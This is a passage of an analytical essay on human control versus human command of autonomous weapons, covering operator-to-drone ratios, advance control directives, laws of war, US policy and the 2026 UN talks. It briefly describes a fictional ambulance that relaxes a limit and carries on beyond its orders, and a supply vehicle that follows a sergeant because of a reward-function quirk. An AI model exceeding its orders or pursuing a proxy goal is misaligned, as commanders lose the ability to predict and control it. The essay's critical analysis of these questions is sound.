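2. A person can intervene, by changing the weapon's settings, switching it off or stopping a particular attack, and has enough time to understand the situation first.
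3. The weapon is predictable and reliable, and its makers have tested it extensively.
4. People are accountable for the weapon throughout its life, from the first design to its retirement.

The second element depends most on the robot-to-human ratio, because an army has to find time to intervene for every robot, each time that robot is about to attack. By contrast, it can test a design once and then build a thousand copies, and it can train an operator once for many missions.

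### Fifteen seconds for each strike

Suppose one operator receives strike requests from 20 armed drones within five minutes. He has an average of 15 seconds for each request (300 ÷ 20), if switching between them takes no time. In that time he has to look at the picture, decide whether the object is a military target, check for civilians nearby and answer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for a single target.

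If a proper check takes 45 seconds, the operator can finish six in the five minutes. The other 14 attacks don't happen if the drones need his consent, and go ahead unchecked if he can only veto them. Checking all 20 would take 900 seconds, so the force would need three operators, or fewer than seven drones per person instead of 20.

He could also approve all 20 without checking them. An inspector who counted approvals in the log would find nothing wrong, because a person had authorised every strike. Measuring how long the operator looked at each target would test the second element better.

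The calculation assumes 20 different targets. If all the drones attack one column of tanks in open country, the operator can judge the column once and approve the 20 strikes together. The number of robots one person can control therefore depends partly on how many separate judgements their targets require.

### Replacing control with command

Hepworth and colleagues make three main arguments against meaningful human control. A weapon that needs continuous supervision also needs a continuous link, which the enemy can jam. Waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine attractive. A rule about individual operators and their controls also fits badly with how armed forces work, because they already assign responsibility through command.

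Under the alternative, a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the events the machine must report. The machine then chooses its own method, within behaviour that engineers have tested and certified. Robots would hold the equivalent of a rank, which would show which missions suit them and where they fit in the flow of information. A machine could also delegate parts of its mission to other machines.

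Delegation between machines could greatly increase the number of robots per person. A commander could give one order to a lead vehicle, which would then direct 20 others. But those 20 would act on the lead vehicle's interpretation of the commander's intent. If the lead vehicle left out an instruction to avoid the road past a school, the others would never receive it. Somebody would have to check the orders that machines give one another, which would use up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

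Hepworth and colleagues overstate how restrictive control is when they write that it assumes "a micro-management approach". Their own definition does not require an operator to steer the machine, and all four of its elements are compatible with a robot that navigates, searches and avoids obstacles by itself. Meaningful human command also keeps most of the four, since it relies on training, testing and accountability. It drops the guarantee that a person can step in during the mission, which is the hardest of the four to keep when one person has many robots.

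### Directives written in advance

The philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt had used the term in an earlier chapter, also titled *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023). She addresses systems that people can't usefully supervise because there are too many at once, or because they act too fast or so slowly that attention wanders. She proposes that commanders make the decisions beforehand, in an "advance control directive".

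To prepare one, a commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They slow the simulation down for a fast system, such as an automatic cyber defence, until they can follow each decision. They speed it up for a slow system, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, so that months of uneventful travel don't bore them. For a swarm, they run many simulations with different risks and study the results.

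The directive then records the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it may work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also separates functions the manufacturer is responsible for from behaviour the commander has authorised. Inaction requires a decision too, and Devitt gives the example of whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

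The officer who signs the directive needs to know the system in detail. Senior officers need a good summary and generally accept ultimate responsibility for the system's use. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible, just as a patient who was misled has not really consented to treatment.

Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Such directives have existed since the 1970s, but she cites a 2020 review by Morrison which found that, despite some successes, they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens.

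Devitt acknowledges this but replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. That is true, but most of the difficulty in medicine comes from the changing situation, and the difficulty is worse in war because an enemy can look for gaps in the instructions. An enemy who captured a few drones could work out, for example, what they do when a vehicle displays a red cross.

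The number of situations to review also grows quickly. If a decision depends on eight yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link works and whether civilians are nearby, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. At two minutes each, a team could review them in about eight and a half hours. With 12 conditions, there are 4,096 combinations, which would take more than 136 hours. A sensible team would group similar cases, but it would have to judge correctly which cases are similar.

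Devitt's machine has less freedom than the one Hepworth and colleagues want, which works out a new course of action from a general statement of intent. Devitt's follows options that people have authorised in some detail, so its effective degrees of freedom should stay close to those it was granted. Under her approach, a directive for the fictional ambulance would have specified what to do in a communications dead zone, and the question of whether the vehicle exceeded its orders might not have come up.

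### Which principles of mission command suit a machine

Robert Bunker wrote his 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army. Hepworth and colleagues revise it based on the fictional evacuation and recent advances in AI.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Reason for the 2026 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A machine cannot trust its commander |
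| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes ("functional confidence") | A machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent gives the machine goals and constraints |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can set the end state and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes ("functionally bounded") | The fictional vehicle found a way round an obstacle that nobody had programmed it for |
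| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can calculate and compare risks |

The revision is smaller than it looks. Two of the four new verdicts have qualifications in brackets, which serve much the same purpose as Bunker's "and no". A working model of its mission is useful to a machine, but Bunker doubted whether understanding could extend beyond technical matters to moral ones, and the new verdict doesn't settle that. Later in the same chapter, Hepworth and colleagues write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", which makes it hard to see how they can be confident that machines have it.

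It is also doubtful that a machine can accept risk, although both assessments give a plain "yes". A machine can calculate that one route has a 10% chance of detection and another 30%. Accepting the risk means deciding that the mission is worth it and answering for the loss if it goes wrong, as the commander does in the story.

Both assessments deny that mutual trust is possible. Hepworth and colleagues think that a commander's one-way confidence in a well-tested machine may be enough, at least for a mission like their evacuation. It probably is enough for many jobs, but tests justify confidence mainly in conditions like those tested. Outside those conditions, mission command relies on trust between people. A commander has to believe that a lieutenant will act sensibly in a situation neither has trained for.

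### Intent in a situation nobody foresaw

Suppose a commander orders a group of armed robots to keep all vehicles off a bridge until six o'clock so that a supply convoy can cross. The convoy crosses at four, and half an hour later a line of cars full of refugees arrives. A lieutenant would see that the order had served its purpose and let them through. The robots could do the same only if they could identify the order's purpose, detect that it had been met, and take account of the refugees, whom the order never mentioned.

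A statement of intent can be short because people fill in what it leaves out. Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine some of this background as constraints and preferences that reflect law, ethics and doctrine. They don't try to predict what it will do in every case, because AI systems are "non-deterministic" and war is too varied. But elsewhere they describe machine understanding in terms of the "more deterministic and binary nature of machine computation". A commander can't be sure what a non-deterministic machine will make of his intent, while a more deterministic and binary one may be too rigid to interpret it at all.

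The evacuation story isn't evidence that a machine would manage this, because the vehicle's response was written as part of the story. The same chapter also describes a self-driving supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers begin to treat it as loyal to him, like a military dog, but it follows him because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. A machine that appears to have followed its commander's intent through ten exercises could likewise have been following something else that happened to give the same result each time.

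Researchers could test the proposal by giving the same written intent to a machine and a group of lieutenants, then confronting both with events that the machine's designers had not known about. Experienced officers would rate the decisions without knowing who had made them. A commander would learn from the ratings how often the machine made choices he would regret, though not whether it understood anything.

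Young and Kott describe a "playbook" approach, in which an operator chooses a ready-made plan for a group of robots, adjusts it and lets them carry it out. The operator can also direct some of the tasks personally. This approach limits the robots to what somebody has planned, but it still lets one person direct several of them.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Limited evidence suggests that soldiers prefer human leadership. In a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), as summarised by Hepworth and colleagues, US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a "centaur" team, in which people direct robots, than in a "minotaur" team, in which a machine directs people.

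The survey measured willingness to deploy, so it can't show which kind of team fights better. Cadets also have little command experience, and veterans of drone units might answer differently. Still, an army that wants volunteers for mixed teams has some reason to keep people visibly in charge.

A high robot-to-human ratio could blur the difference between the two. The operator with 20 strike requests nominally leads a centaur team. He still approves or rejects each strike, but he no longer directs the battle, because the drones' requests determine what he looks at, in what order and for how long, and leave him no time to think about anything else.

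### Fewer robots or narrower tasks

Hepworth and colleagues argue that because a person can't supervise many fast machines in battle when communications are jammed, he should command them instead. The same problem also supports the rival conclusion that if one person can't judge the attacks, the force should give him fewer robots, or narrow the mission's targets, area and duration until he can.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, takes a similar position. Devitt reports that the ICRC wants effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and switch a weapon off in time. Its 2021 recommendations also included limits on targets and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's use.

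Narrowing a drone's task can greatly reduce the chance that it encounters something its commander did not know about. A commander who lets a drone attack any military radar in a 2-by-2-kilometre square for ten minutes can study the square just before launch, and little is likely to change before the time is up. If he allows five hours in a 20-by-20-kilometre square, the area is 100 times as large and the time 30 times as long, so something he did not know about has roughly 3,000 times as many chances to enter. The type of target also matters, because many civilians own trucks but few own anything that resembles a military radar.

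Those who prefer command to control can object that people are scarce. Using three operators instead of one means training and protecting three people in a war where both sides hunt drone crews. This is a serious burden for a country like Ukraine, but it arises only when each operator is given fewer robots. Giving drones narrower tasks requires no extra operators, although it may require more drones because each one covers less ground.

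Another reply is that the enemy decides how many judgements a defender has to make. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute, the defender has no control over the pace. This argument is convincing for missile defence, but there the task is already narrow, because the weapon attacks only fast objects heading for the ship. The Patriot shootings show that a defensive system can fire on friendly aircraft in the same airspace if its software mistakes them for missiles.

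Tired or badly trained people often approve a machine's mistakes, so it is also fair to ask whether human judgement deserves so much protection. The same doubt applies to the commander's intent, because people write that too, and they write it earlier, when they know less about the situation.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a machine should do when it reaches a limit and cannot ask anyone. A drone restricted to a small area, a short time and a narrow list of targets is already working under a commander's orders without continuous supervision, which is what Hepworth and colleagues want. Their ambulance relaxes the limit and carries on, whereas the other side would have it stop. For a weapon, stopping is the better default, because the force may get another chance at a missed target but cannot undo a civilian's death.

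### What the law requires of people who plan attacks

The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

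These duties don't require a person to watch each weapon until it hits; a commander can't recall an artillery shell after firing it. But the same article requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a drone has no link, its commander cannot do this after launch, even if he learns something new. Either the drone has to detect the change itself, or he has to keep the mission short enough that a change is unlikely.

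What counts as "an attack" matters more when the ratio of robots to people is high. If a commander sends 20 drones into an area to find and strike vehicles, this could count as one attack, which he judges once before launch, or as 20 attacks, each of which needs its own judgement about a particular vehicle and the people around it. The first reading makes a high ratio easy to justify. That reading is reasonable if the drones are sent against one known tank column, but much less so if they may strike 20 unrelated vehicles over several hours.

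The duty to take "feasible" precautions is similarly difficult to apply. An operator with 15 seconds per target can truthfully say that he had no time to verify each one. But whoever gave him 20 drones could feasibly have given him seven. It would be odd if a force could reduce its legal duties by overloading its own staff, so the duty ought to cover the decision about how many drones each operator controls, as well as the conduct of the strike.

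The law leaves the weighing of civilian harm to the commander's judgement. Devitt explains that others then assess the decision against the standard of a "reasonable military commander". This standard is awkward to apply to a machine's choice, because the commander may never have considered the specific target. A court would probably have to ask whether a reasonable commander would have launched that machine, with those limits, into that area.

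Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Devitt notes that international law does not specifically rule out automation or autonomy in military systems, so a review must consider the particular weapon and its use. A weapon that passed its review with one operator per drone could be much harder to use lawfully with one operator for 20 drones, so a large change in the ratio is a good reason for another review.

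### When a commander answers for others

Under Article 86 of the protocol, commanders are not free of responsibility for a subordinate's war crime if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule for military commanders who "should have known".

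This rule fits robots badly because it depends on a subordinate committing a crime, and a robot has no criminal intent and cannot be punished. If a drone kills a family because its software mistook their tractor for a tank, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. He then answers mainly for his own decision to launch. A prosecutor might have a case if he knew that the drone often made this mistake and sent it over farmland anyway, but there may be no one to convict if he relied in good faith on tests that missed the problem.

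Critics call this an accountability gap or responsibility gap. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people designed, tested, approved and deployed the weapon. This is a good answer to the claim that the machine acted entirely by itself. But a chain of decisions does not guarantee that anyone in it was at fault, because the designer, tester and commander can each act reasonably and still cause a disaster together.

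Part of the confusion comes from different meanings of responsibility. Criminal guilt requires fault, but a commander's accountability under the Australian doctrine does not, so it covers robots as well as platoons. Under the protocol, the state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation even if no individual is guilty. Meaningful human command makes clear who is accountable within the armed forces but does not close the gap in criminal law.

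The opposite danger is that an army blames whoever was closest to the strike. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system he could hardly influence. In her view, moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on a decision. An operator who approved 20 strikes in five minutes would have had little of any of these, though every strike would be recorded under his name. The officer who set the number of robots per operator had more time and more choice, and bears more of the moral responsibility.

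A force can make responsibility easier to establish afterwards by recording who decided what. Devitt describes Australia's 2019 system of control, which runs from legal and design decisions through testing and certification to the decisions to deploy and use a weapon. The system requires an auditable record. Such a record should include how many robots each operator was assigned and who approved that number.

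### The wording of US policy

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The central requirement of the earlier version, quoted in Caton's survey for the U.S. Army War College, was that systems let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision, which Hepworth and colleagues still cite in 2026, kept that wording.

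The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack, and the directive does not define "appropriate" as a number of robots per operator or a length of time for judgement. One can therefore defend a judgement made hours before launch against a warship in an empty sea, yet reject 15 seconds of judgement as inadequate in a crowded city. But the phrase gives a commander little help in deciding how many drones to assign to an operator.

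The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes supervised ones, so a force can't avoid the policy just by having a person supervise the weapon. But the earlier version excluded unarmed platforms. Caton considered this a possible weakness, since an automated convoy truck that goes out of control can also injure people. That version would not have covered the self-driving ambulance, although a soldier's life depended on its decisions.

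### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), an Associated Press report.

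Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 to start negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

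The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The article, which draws on a Swiss broadcaster, gives the replacement as "develop", probably a translation of the same word as "elaborate". With either verb, countries that oppose a treaty can take part without having agreed to one.

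The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the countries whose opposition weakened the agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a binding protocol. So a government that relies heavily on drones in war can still accept limits on autonomy.

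In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not follow with a clear and immediate mandate. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for hostilities to remain within the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

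Hepworth and colleagues report that the experts have replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase doesn't settle how many machines one person may control. A government could use it to defend one human decision covering 100 interceptors during a missile attack, or to demand one operator for every armed drone in a city. To settle such cases, the experts would have to specify which targets a machine may attack, over what area and for how long, and how much time a person must have to judge each attack.
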